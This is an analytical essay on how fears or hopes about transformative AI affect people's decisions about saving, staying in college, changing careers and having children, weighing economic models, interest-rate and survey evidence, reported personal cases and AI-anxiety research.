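Somebody might stop saving because they expect AI to cause extinction, or because they expect it to make everyone so rich that a pension would add almost nothing to what they already have. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call these two extremes "doom" and "bliss" and show that a person's savings are irrelevant in both. Someone who gives doom a 30% chance and bliss 50% may therefore save very little without being especially pessimistic.

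The economics blogger Nicholas Decker doubts that abundance would make savings worthless. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), he points out that growth also brings things that nobody could buy before. If a future dollar can buy a cure for aging, for example, people have a reason to save more now.

AI might also replace human workers without making everyone rich. People who lived on wages would then have to live on what they owned or on what the government gave them. In the model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households that expect AI to take over their work compete to build up wealth beforehand because that wealth will determine their share of what AI produces. AI could also disappoint, in which case people would clearly need private savings. A TribLive commentary responding to Elon Musk's claim that saving is unnecessary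 describes a future in which the data centers don't pay off, share prices stay low for years and governments struggle to pay for pensions.

These futures can partly cancel out. Suppose somebody gives extinction a 10% chance, abundance 20%, an ordinary future 50% and a future without wages 20%. They think a saved dollar would be useless in the first two and three times as valuable as usual in the last. Then

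value of a saved dollar = 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1

and they should value saving slightly more than if they had never heard of AI. The weights are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the 3. It would be lower if a government seized private wealth, or if the savings were in shares of companies that AI had ruined. But people who multiply their pension by the chance of survival and stop there have left out the future in which they would need it most.

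### Which mistakes people can undo

People who are unsure of their probabilities can still compare how bad each mistake would be and whether they could reverse it. Saving is fairly easy to reverse. Someone who saves can still spend the money if they become convinced in 2029 that the end is near, but they can't get it back if they spend it in 2026 and turn out to be wrong. Pension accounts make early spending more expensive, though often not prohibitively. A commenter in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* mentions that American first-time home buyers can withdraw money from some retirement accounts without the usual 10% penalty. An employer match of 50 cents per dollar saved also more than covers that penalty.

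The two mistakes also lead to unequal regret. In the LessWrong discussion *Rational retirement plans*, one person advises against saving, and a commenter replies that reaching retirement age with no savings "sucks pretty badly". The commenter accepts that expecting superintelligence soon can justify saving less, but thinks it probably doesn't justify saving nothing.

Leaving university is harder to reverse. Take a student with two years left who thinks about quitting. If she stays and catastrophe comes before the degree has been of any use to her, she has lost two years that she could have spent in some better way. If she leaves and it doesn't come, she may earn less for the next forty years. She should leave only if

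*p* × (regret from staying) > (1 − *p*) × (regret from leaving)

where *p* is the chance that catastrophe comes first. If leaving by mistake would be ten times as bad as staying by mistake, *p* has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If it would be four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. A 10% risk is nowhere near either figure.

A student who hates her course, or has an excellent job offer, would regret staying much more, and might have good reason to leave even if AI posed no danger. She might also think that AI will make her degree worthless to employers. She would then regret leaving less, but this is a prediction about jobs and needs separate evidence. If she wants to leave to work on AI safety, she hopes mostly to benefit other people, so she needs to compare how much she could help with and without the degree.

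A leave of absence may suit her better than quitting. She keeps the right to return for a year or so while she learns more about AI and finds out whether she likes what she is doing instead. One risk is that people who interrupt their studies don't always go back.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) advises readers to avoid drastic, irreversible changes. He thinks an ordinary life is good for people's state of mind, keeps them close to friends and colleagues, and protects them if the future turns out to be normal. He considers such a life worth living even for someone whose p(doom) is very high and whose timeline is short.

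This advice is sensible for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, but not at every probability. Someone who is 95% sure of having three years left would be foolish to spend two of them on a course she dislikes. Some ordinary choices are also irreversible, with or without AI. A person who spends their thirties working every weekend for a promotion can't get those years back.

### Whether to have children

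Someone who saves for a pension gives up some of their own comfort now for their own comfort later. Having a child also affects the child, who cannot consent to it. Prospective parents therefore have to consider whether a life that might be short would be good for the child, as well as what they themselves would gain or lose.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote, "I'm not going to have kids because I won't want them to die early", and added that career had nothing to do with it. The feeling is easy to understand, since a parent would normally do almost anything to prevent a child's early death.

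Philosophers usually reply that refusing to have a child doesn't give that child a longer life. Death at ten is terrible for a child because it takes away the years that would have followed, but a child who is never born doesn't get those years either. Derek Parfit made this puzzle well known in the 1980s as part of what he called the non-identity problem. If a life is worth living while it lasts, it is hard to say who would have been better off without it. Around 1800, about four in ten children worldwide died before they were five. Few people now think those children were wronged by being born, although their parents had much less choice about having them.

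David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks it is always wrong to have children, rejects this reply. He argues that avoiding a person's suffering is good even if the person never exists, while missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists. On this view, a possible child's suffering is a reason not to have the child, but the child's happiness is not a reason to have them. This argument would apply equally if AI were harmless, so people who wanted children before they heard about AI have presumably already rejected it.

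A more moderate objection to having a child is that parents take on a duty to protect it, and somebody who expects to fail at this within a few years might reasonably decline that duty. The child might also grow up frightened. Both concerns become stronger as the probability of catastrophe rises, and both depend on how the risk is spread over time. For a child who would otherwise live to 80, a single 10% risk of death by 2030 lowers life expectancy to about 72 years. A constant 2.4% risk every year lowers it to about 35, and the chance of reaching 18 is only about 65%. Many people who would accept the first risk for a child would hesitate at the second.

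Parents can also err by planning too heavily around AI. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, a parent who asks whether it is fair to children to have them also fears becoming a "crackpot" whose children are unprepared for a fairly normal future. Another parent, in *Personal AI Planning*, expects serious changes within two to five years but is raising children for roughly the world of the recent past.

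Reversibility is less useful as a guide to whether to have a child, because people can't undo having one or, past a certain age, not having had one. A couple aged 28 could wait until 2031 to see what happens, with only a modest downside. For a couple aged 40, waiting that long would probably mean not having a child.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The Cold War is the nearest precedent for a whole population expecting possible annihilation. According to Gallup polls, 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 thought there was at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989, 29% did. If people treat extinction as a reason not to save, Americans should have saved less when they were more afraid.

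In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod used national data to test whether the threat of nuclear war reduces saving. He added a measure of the threat to a standard equation for predicting private saving. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. In every test, Americans saved significantly less when the threat was greater, and the effect was large.

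Slemrod rightly didn't regard this as conclusive. The editors had moved the clock only about a dozen times in four decades, so the study covers few separate episodes, and inflation, taxes and recessions were changing in the same years. The theory implies that Americans should have saved more as fear of nuclear war faded after 1990, but their personal saving rate fell from over 8% of disposable income to around 5% by 2000. The stock market boom probably explains much of the fall, since people whose shares are rising feel less need to save, but the end of the threat evidently wasn't enough to outweigh it.

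Individual answers provide better evidence, because everyone in a survey faces the same economy. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, and more likely to be running down what they had. They also planned to save less. The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. It could still reflect some trait they didn't measure, such as a general sense that planning is useless, which would make people both expect war and spend their money. (Chow and colleagues cite these studies but mistakenly describe fear of war as going with *higher* saving.)

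Research on individual illness makes the causal claim more convincing. Chow and colleagues describe several such studies. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. In another Malawian study, people who underestimated their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer. Among people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, those who learned of it early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

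People do respond to a shorter expected life, at least when the danger is their own and they have good reason to believe in it. Huntington's is close to certain for people who carry the gene, whereas a warning about AI is a disputed guess by strangers. AI risk may also arouse less emotion, which Wiggins (2026) argues is largely how people judge a risk. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, he imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He expects that most people would reject it, yet similar estimates about AI provoke much less alarm. Someone can therefore tell a pollster that the risk is 10% without considering it when they save for retirement.

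### What interest rates can show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at what investors do instead. An interest rate balances the money people want to lend against the money others want to borrow. If many people decided that saving was pointless, lenders would become scarce and real interest rates (those left after inflation) would rise. In the simplest textbook model,

*r* = ρ + *g* / σ

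where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, *g* is the growth rate of spending, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1%, *g* at 1% and σ at 1, the interest rate is 2%. A lasting extinction risk of 2.4% a year adds to ρ and raises the rate to about 4.4%. If AI instead made the economy grow by 30% a year, people would expect to be rich and would see little reason to save, and the rate would be 31%.

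Real interest rates were far below this level when Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6%, and in the autumn of 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or market prices were badly wrong. AI has since improved much faster than most forecasters expected, which makes it more plausible than it seemed then that the markets were wrong.

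Interest rates may not reveal a fear of extinction, for several reasons. An investor who correctly predicts extinction can't collect on the bet afterward, so she gains only by spending her money sooner. Most savings also belong to people who may never have thought about AI when they chose a pension plan. Chow and colleagues accept that rates wouldn't move if everyone were short-sighted, but argue that far-sighted financial markets would be enough to move them. Uncertainty can also lower rates, since people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more as a precaution. The statistical evidence from Chow and colleagues concerns economic growth rather than extinction. In surveys from up to 89 countries, higher expected growth went with higher real rates, but in many of the comparisons it explained only a few percent of the variation.

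In the July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi tested the idea on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading labs released major models. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around those dates, the opposite of the simple prediction. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

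Taken literally, the simple model implies that the average release convinced investors that growth would be slower or that doom and bliss were less likely. If only the probability of doom or bliss changed, each release lowered investors' estimate of its yearly value by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty such cuts would total about 3 points, so investors must have started with a very high estimate, unless other news kept raising it between releases.

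Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. AI may enrich wealthy people, who save much of what they gain, and this saving pushes interest rates down. AI may also make government debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion, because tax revenue would grow much faster than spending. The type of model may matter as well. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the test to models that anyone can download, and yields rose around their releases.

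A large rise in bond yields alone would not show that investors expected extinction either. They would have less reason to save whether they expected AI to kill them or to make them rich.

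## Changes people report in study, work, saving and family plans

Interest rates reflect the decisions of millions of people but don't show anyone's reasons. Some people have explained theirs in public, including a student who left MIT because she feared she wouldn't live to graduate and a researcher who doesn't save for retirement. A named person's account shows that such a decision has happened at least once, and a journalist's collection of cases shows that it has happened several times among people the journalist could find. Surveys can estimate how many people say they have changed their plans, although people may be wrong about why. Records of enrollment, pension payments or births are the best evidence of what people did, but they usually don't show the reason.

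Nearly all the evidence about fear of extinction comes from named people and small groups of cases. The surveys mostly measure fear about jobs.

### Students who left or changed course

Alice Blair entered MIT in 2023 and later left. Forbes interviewed her in 2025 for a report on students dropping out because of AI, though most people who know her story probably read a retelling. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports that Blair was concerned she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. Blair expected human extinction in a large majority of the scenarios she considered.

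Landymore's headline replaces Blair's "might" with "will". Students who start in 2023 normally graduate in 2027, before most people who warn about extinction expect it to happen. Even in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, people survive until 2030.

Blair had other reasons to leave MIT. She had hoped to meet people there who cared about making AI safe and was apparently disappointed. She also found work as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction. A student with the same fear but no job offer might well have stayed. In March 2026, Blair was still writing a newsletter about safety research.

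Landymore also quotes Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club and sympathized with students who leave. He gave a different reason from Blair's, saying that if AI is about to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year in college is a year taken from a short career. This argument doesn't depend on AI killing anyone, but a reader could easily think that he and Blair feared the same thing.

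A student who asked for college advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people take extinction risk seriously, was also thinking about jobs. The student felt worse at coding than ChatGPT and expected fierce competition for computer science positions. One commenter strongly advised almost anyone who wanted an influential career against dropping out without an excellent alternative. The commenter thought degrees might become more useful to employers, because AI may raise the weakest applicants' results on work tests, making candidates harder to tell apart. Another commenter warned the student not to rely on a popular forecast of when AGI would arrive, since a model could meet the forecast's criteria by passing four tests and still be unable to do an office job.

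Far more students have changed subjects because of AI than have left college over it. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports an October 2025 online survey of 3,801 American students, conducted with the Lumina Foundation. In the survey, 16% said they had already changed their major or field of study because of AI's "potential impact", a figure that has been widely quoted. The share was 21% among men and 12% among women. Gallup used an opt-in panel, so the percentages may not hold for students in general.

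Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that, in response to a question about AI's effect on "the job market or on specific industries", 47% of students said they had thought at least a fair amount about changing their field. The survey wasn't about extinction, and someone who expected everyone to die by 2030 would have little reason to train for a different career.

Even as a measure of fear about jobs, 16% may be too high. The US Department of Education followed students who started college in 2011–12 and found that about 30% of those who had declared a major changed it within three years. If that rate still roughly holds, the 16% figure would mean that AI prompted about half of all changes. It seems more likely that some students would have switched anyway and now mention AI when asked why. The survey that produced the 16% figure also found that about one student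 in seven called preparing for AI and other new technology an important reason for enrolling.

Axios' *The big college major rethink* reports a similar survey of 2,000 students by Superhuman, a company that sells AI writing tools. Of those students, 22% had changed their major or concentration because of concerns about the job market, though those concerns may not have involved AI. The article also describes two students who reacted to AI in nearly opposite ways. Burton Baecker, an accounting student in California, found that AI could do much of his classwork and added finance to broaden his options. Sammy White, who studies dramatic writing in New York, decided that if AI was going to affect every career, he might as well study what he loved.

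Students who think about leaving college mostly have other worries. Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) found that 33% of enrolled adults had considered withdrawing in the previous six months, most often because of emotional stress or mental health, followed by cost. Fear of AI could be part of that stress, but the survey can't show whether it is. College records collected by the National Student Clearinghouse show that American enrollment rose slightly in the fall of 2025 while the number of computer science students fell. This fits a worry about programming jobs much better than a widespread belief that degrees are pointless because the world is ending. However, a few hundred students leaving out of fear wouldn't noticeably change those totals.

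### Moving into AI safety and out of AI companies

Resignations are easy to verify, but the motives behind them are not. In the posts that Forlini quotes, Jacob Coxon complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly". He evidently meant it, since he gave up Anthropic shares to leave. His complaint is a moral objection to taking part in the work, and he didn't say he was leaving to make the most of his last few years.

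Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, took a bigger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later withdrew its threat to take the shares.

Other departures had more ordinary causes. In a farewell message to colleagues, an OpenAI employee wrote that they could no longer see a place there for their work, and warned that the company's approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems that could arrive this decade. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving writes that when he left Google DeepMind for the British government's AI institute, he thought he was putting technical research aside to advise on policy. People like these already worked on the dangers of AI and changed employers to continue, so their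 moves don't show that a warning changed anyone's occupation.

Many people with the same fears stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning while leading a safety team at Anthropic. Many others signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI development, which did not require them to quit. Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* describes a founder, Jonathan Liu, who hopes that superintelligence will bring a utopia without work but also thinks it could kill everyone. He built Cupidly, an AI agent that swiped through a dating app for its users, and shut it down because the app was banning Cupidly's users.

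The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours has said that more than 3,000 people told it they had significantly changed their career plans because of its work. This total depends on what people chose to report, and it covers every problem the charity recommends, including pandemics, not just AI safety. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, says about 80% of its alumni work in the field. But it picks participants who already want such careers, so many of them might have found jobs without it.

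Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. The increase is evidence that people took jobs in the field, but it doesn't show that they did so out of fear of extinction. Funders had more money for hiring, and some people may have taken the jobs because they were interesting or well paid. Even if all 1,100 had changed careers out of fear, they would be a tiny group compared with the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States alone.

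It also matters whether a person's plans were already changing before they encountered a scenario. One person who took an introductory course on AI safety raised their p(doom) from 10% to 50% after discussing what would happen if somebody suddenly released a human-level AI agent. This person had left a job in the hope of finding work in AI safety. People who sign up for such a course are usually worried already, so the discussion may have strengthened a decision that was well under way rather than prompted a new one.

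People can also draw the opposite conclusion from a warning. An organizer of workshops on AI risk recalled that their conversations had the most obvious effect on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant took a job at OpenAI making models more capable.

### Retirement saving

Most of the published evidence that people have given up on retirement saving because of AI comes from two men who run organizations that warn about extinction. Wong (2025) quotes both in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an August *Atlantic* article. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said he didn't save because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be "fully automated" by the time he could use a pension, and added, "if we're around".

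Soares's reason is that he expects to be dead, while Hendrycks mainly described a world where machines do all the work, with extinction as a qualification. Futurism's *AI Death Cult* nevertheless reported that Hendrycks also expected humanity to be gone by then. Anyone who read only that version would count two people who expected no future, when *The Atlantic* had found one.

Soares told the story again in October 2026, in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. He said he had a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time at Google and hadn't contributed to it for a decade. This detail, which headlines emphasized, proves very little because people normally can't pay into a former employer's plan. His plain statement that he doesn't save for retirement is much better evidence, although nobody outside his household can check it.

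He stopped saving around 2016, before the start of the ten years in which he estimates extinction is more likely than not, so that estimate can't be why he stopped. He may have held a similar view then, or he may have stopped for a more ordinary reason, as people who leave a large company for a small charity often do.

TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reports that the expert thinks people "could absolutely still stop" the race to build dangerous AI. That remark is hard to reconcile with Wilkins (2026), *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, whose full headline gives his certainty that everyone will die as the reason. Esposito (2026), *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*, appeared a day later on a personal finance site. Someone who saw all three in one week could think they showed a trend, but they were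 all about one man and a choice he had made ten years earlier.

Forum posts add arguments rather than cases. *Mourning a life without AI* lists choices that "make much less sense if superintelligence arrives within 10 years", including a long education, a retirement plan, real estate and another pair of winter boots. The post says what people might reasonably stop doing, not how many have stopped. (The boots, at least, would be useful the first winter.)

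The weakest evidence is second-hand. *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg's column in a Chicago newspaper, mentions one neighbor who is very worried about AI and another who is storing freeze-dried food. It names neither, and the second may be preparing for blizzards. Stockpiling is also close to the opposite of what Soares does, since people who store food expect to live long enough to use it.

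No survey seems to have asked a random sample of people whether AI has changed how much they save. The closest substitutes are Russett and Slemrod's 1990 surveys on nuclear war, in which people who thought war was more likely tended to save less.

### Having children

In September 2026, CNN's *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described parents who were afraid that AI would end humanity before their children grew up. It opens with Molly Kinder, who read warnings about AI on her phone while walking home from her children's elementary school. Kinder used to work at the Brookings Institution and founded an organization that studies AI's effects on society, according to a Turkish summary of the report, *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026). She knew the subject well, but says she reacted as a mother.

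Liz Black, a writer who lives near Philadelphia, thought for a long time about climate change before she decided to have a child. Her son was born about three and a half years before Kalaycı's report. Superintelligence didn't affect her decision, but she now fears it constantly and feels that a small group of people is holding everyone else hostage. Kalaycı adds that other mothers had asked on online forums what it meant to have brought children into such a world.

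The CNN report shows that some parents are frightened and a few have become politically active. A mother from North Carolina went to Washington to ask her representatives to stop AI development, and Kinder wants to set up a group called something like Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk. Everyone the summary describes already had children, so the report can't show that AI led anyone to have fewer.

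People still deciding whether to have children have debated on LessWrong for years whether AI should affect their choice. One contributor to *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* leans against having a child because it would interfere with work on reducing AI risk, and doesn't mention the child's prospects. Another suggests having children sooner, since the first years are the hardest and older children will need less attention if AI starts changing everything. A third thinks AI makes little difference to the decision.

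Part of the debate in *Would you have a baby in 2024* is about whether a child could ever do useful intellectual work. One commenter compares the possibility that they couldn't to the possibility that a child will have an intellectual disability, and argues that people who would love such a child are ready to be parents whatever AI can do. A reader replying to *Mourning a life without AI* thinks anyone who wants a family has a better than 90% chance of raising one fairly normally. The reader asks the writer to say that he doesn't *want* a family because of AGI, instead of implying that he can't have one.

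AI can also change how people bring up the children they have, which birth records would not show. The mother who wrote *Raising children on the eve of AI* takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but says little about it to her children, one of whom became interested in human extinction after learning about dinosaurs. She does keep them away from chatbots because she fears they might become too attached to one.

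In large surveys about why people don't have children, respondents mostly cite money. The United Nations Population Fund's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026) reports on a survey of over 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries, who most often cited financial security, stable employment and housing as obstacles. YouGov's *The expense of having children is the most common main reason* also found that money was the most common main reason among British adults who would rather stay childless. In a survey of 3,000 Americans reported by The Independent (2025), respondents named finances as a reason for limiting family size twice as often as anything else.

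Some surveys also find a vaguer anxiety about the future. In a Pew survey described in NewsNation's *Why no children*, 38% of childless Americans under 50 who thought they were unlikely to have children called "concerns about the state of the world" a major reason. Pew's list of reasons did not include AI, so anyone who feared it would probably have chosen this one, along with people worried about war or politics. Population Connection's *Fertility Intentions and Outcomes* (2025) also found that worries about the state of the world affected people's decisions, though the group campaigns for slower population growth and would presumably welcome such a result.

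Both surveys took place before the warnings of September 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that in mid-2026 young Americans were already increasingly worried that AI would take jobs. If AI reduces births over the next few years, it may do so mostly by making people less sure of their income, which a survey would record as a worry about money.

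### What happened with climate change

People have cited climate change for longer than AI as a reason for being reluctant to have children, so researchers can compare what they told pollsters with what they did. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Hesitant people may still have children, as Liz Black did, and many of the respondents were still at school.

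Gauthier, Mynarska and Alkoç (2026), in *The ambivalent childbearing motivations among young adults*, find that many people see the benefits of having children but give more weight to their concerns. A person with mixed feelings can sincerely give climate change as the reason for hesitating one year and rent the next. People's plans also change. Americans in one long-running study had somewhat fewer children on average than they had intended at 24, and many had more or fewer than planned.

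The economists Ben Lockwood, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald studied actual births using a large British survey that returns to the same households every year. They followed people who had no children at the start. Those with no commitment to a green lifestyle were about 60% more likely to have a child than those who were most committed. The difference remained after the economists allowed for age, income, education and other characteristics.

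This suggests that the hesitation is sometimes real, but it doesn't show that fear of climate change prevented births. The economists measured how environmentally friendly people's lives were and didn't measure their fear. Committed environmentalists may also differ from other people in what they want from life, in ways the survey didn't cover.

Even a large effect on committed people can have a small effect on the population. Suppose that a share *s* of childless people are deeply committed and that their commitment alone lowers their chance of having a child to 1/1.6, or about 63%, of what it would otherwise be. Then

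fall in first births = *s* × (1 − 1/1.6) ≈ 0.375 × *s*

If one person in ten is deeply committed, first births fall by less than 4%. Most people would expect a much larger fall after reading that 39% of respondents told Hickman's team they were hesitant to have children.

Nobody has either number for AI. The 27% of American voters who called extinction likely is probably a poor estimate of *s*, because few of them ranked AI among their top issues and they are probably much less committed than people who have organized their lives around the environment. Births in the United States had been falling since 2007, long before most people had heard of p(doom), so a further fall wouldn't by itself point to AI.

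### Why the cases can't show how common this is

Reporters can fairly easily find people who changed their lives over AI, because many of them work for organizations that want press coverage, as Blair, Soares and Hendrycks do. The three have friends and colleagues who mostly share their fears, which makes their choices easier to live with. Each also had an income that didn't depend on the usual career path, so they are a poor guide to what a frightened nurse or electrician would do.

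Newspapers then choose the striking cases from those they find. A student who worries about AI but finishes a degree wouldn't make the news, although there may be thousands of such students. An article about five students who left college over AI would read the same whether they were the only ones in the country or five out of 5,000. The United States has about 19 million college students, so five would be about one in four million, and 5,000 would be about one in 4,000. Both numbers would be too small to notice in national statistics.

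People also tend to give one reason for choices that had several. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked why, they cited the quality of the knit and nobody mentioned position. People probably know more about their reasons for leaving a university, since they consider that choice far more carefully. But a person who was unhappy there, had a job offer and feared extinction will get the most attention for mentioning the fear.

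Judging how the warning affected any of these people requires knowing what they would have done if they had never heard it. Blair may not know that herself, and an interviewer can't find it out by asking her.

Published cases can also understate how often people change their plans because of AI. Some people may have had fewer children or saved less without telling anyone why, since the subject still sounds eccentric in many families. Others may have made small changes that they don't think of as decisions, such as putting off a pension form.

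### A study that could measure the effect

A good study would survey the same random sample of tens of thousands of adults every year. Interviewers would first ask about plans for study, work, saving and children without mentioning AI, because people who have just answered questions about extinction may connect their plans to it. They would then ask how likely people think an AI catastrophe is and when it might happen. Separate questions would cover the fear of losing a job and the hope that AI will make everyone rich, since either of these, like expecting a catastrophe, can lead someone to save less or leave college.

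With the participants' permission, the researchers would link the answers to college enrollment, pension contributions and birth records. They could then compare people whose estimated chance of catastrophe rose between two interviews with similar people whose estimate stayed the same, to see whether they later behaved differently. This would rule out stable differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament, but not events that changed both the estimate and the behavior, such as a layoff that made someone more pessimistic about AI and unable to save.

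An experiment would deal with that problem by deciding at random who hears a warning, but it would need an enormous number of people. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the share who would make the choice anyway and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 20% of childless participants would normally have a baby within two years, and that this falls to 18% among people who become convinced that catastrophe is likely. If the warning convinced everyone, 6,400 people in each group would be enough. If it convinced one in ten, the average difference would shrink to 0.2 percentage points and each group would need 640,000.

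Frightening people to find out whether they give up on having children would also be hard to justify. In the Malawian experiment on life expectancy, researchers could correct a mistaken belief with reliable figures, but no such figures exist for AI. A more acceptable experiment might recruit people who are already very worried and offer a random half of them several conversations with well-informed skeptics. Researchers would then check whether that half saved more or stayed in college more often than the other half.

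Existing records could provide a rougher test sooner. Pension providers know how much each customer contributed before and after September 8, 2026, when Coxon posted his thread, and could compare age groups or regions that followed the story closely with those that followed it less. Birth records will take longer, because if couples stopped trying for a baby that week, births would not fall until June 2027.

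## Fear, distress and the motivation to act

People can lose sleep over AI and still keep working, saving and raising children. Enrollment and birth records would not show this fear, but it can do harm and may affect whether people try to do anything about the danger.

Worry can be proportionate to a risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, thinks about it now and then and sometimes feels sick after reading the news does not need treatment. Worry becomes impairing distress when it disrupts someone's sleep, work or friendships, whether or not their estimate is right. A clinical disorder has to meet set criteria. For generalized anxiety disorder, American psychiatrists look for excessive worry about several subjects on most days for at least six months. The person must also find the worry hard to control, have symptoms such as poor sleep or muscle tension, and suffer significantly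 from it.

"AI anxiety" is not an official diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the psychiatric literature, Jo (2026) treats it as a form of stress that can make existing problems worse. Jo wants clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the real threat. This is feasible when the patient fears losing a particular job, but experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction range from almost zero to 99.99%, so therapists have no agreed figure to compare that fear with. They can more easily find out whether the patient is sleeping and going to work. They can also usually distinguish a delusion, such as the belief that a chatbot is threatening the patient through the television, from the belief that AI might kill everyone by 2035, which some leading researchers share.

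Jo also describes Li and Huang's theory of how people come to fear AI. They may have a bad experience with it, see it harm someone else, hear or read that it is dangerous, or feel uneasy because they have no relevant experience. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people who fear one must have acquired the fear in the last two ways. Warnings and stories therefore probably matter more for this fear than for the fear of losing a job, which people can develop after seeing a colleague laid off.

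### What the anxiety scales ask

Researchers often measure AI anxiety with the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang published in 2022. People rate its 21 statements from 1 to 7. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, divides them into eight about learning to use AI, six about jobs, four about wider social and technical risks, and three about humanlike machines. A typical statement, quoted in *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, is "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious".

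None of these groups of statements is about human extinction. The closest are about AI getting out of control, and *Is employment anxiety among vocal music students associated with AI replacement concerns?* used a shortened version that combined loss of control, malfunction and misuse in one statement.

Imagine a programmer who loves using AI and has a secure job but is terrified that it will kill everyone. Even if she gives the highest rating to every statement outside learning and jobs, her score is

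14 × 1 + 7 × 7 = 63

out of a possible 147. Someone who dreads learning to use AI and losing their job to it, but has no other fears about it, scores 14 × 7 + 7 × 1 = 105. A high average score in a group of students therefore says very little about how many of them fear extinction.

Other research also focuses on personal harms. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* defines the threat as harm to people's own opportunities, abilities, careers or status. *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)* (2025) proposes a new clinical concept for distress about losing work to AI. Li and Huang do include existential risk as one of eight kinds of AI anxiety.

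In a peer-reviewed study, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that 96% of 300 people in Saudi Arabia had a fear of death related to advances in AI. They recruited participants through social media and excluded anyone with a history of mental illness. They used a general questionnaire about death, fate, guilt and the meaning of life, adding the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. None of the statements mentions AI killing anyone, so the study did not directly measure fear of extinction.

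The 96% is not a believable measure of fear about AI. Nearly half of the participants (47.7%) said they didn't know about recent developments such as ChatGPT. The researchers also seem to have counted a fear if someone gave an anxious answer to any of the two or three statements about it. That would explain why 79% were counted as anxious about emptiness when neither statement about it got anxious answers from more than 57%. And 82% answered no to "I know life has meaning", so either many people misread the question or something went wrong with the data.

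### What surveys and therapists reported in 2026

Two American surveys in the spring of 2026 asked about anxiety over AI, and organizations that provide or represent mental health care paid for both. One appears in the *2026 Pulse on Mental Health Report* (2026) from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy and psychiatry. Wakefield Research surveyed 2,000 adults for the report in March, and 21% named the increasing use of AI as a source of anxiety, while 48% named their finances.

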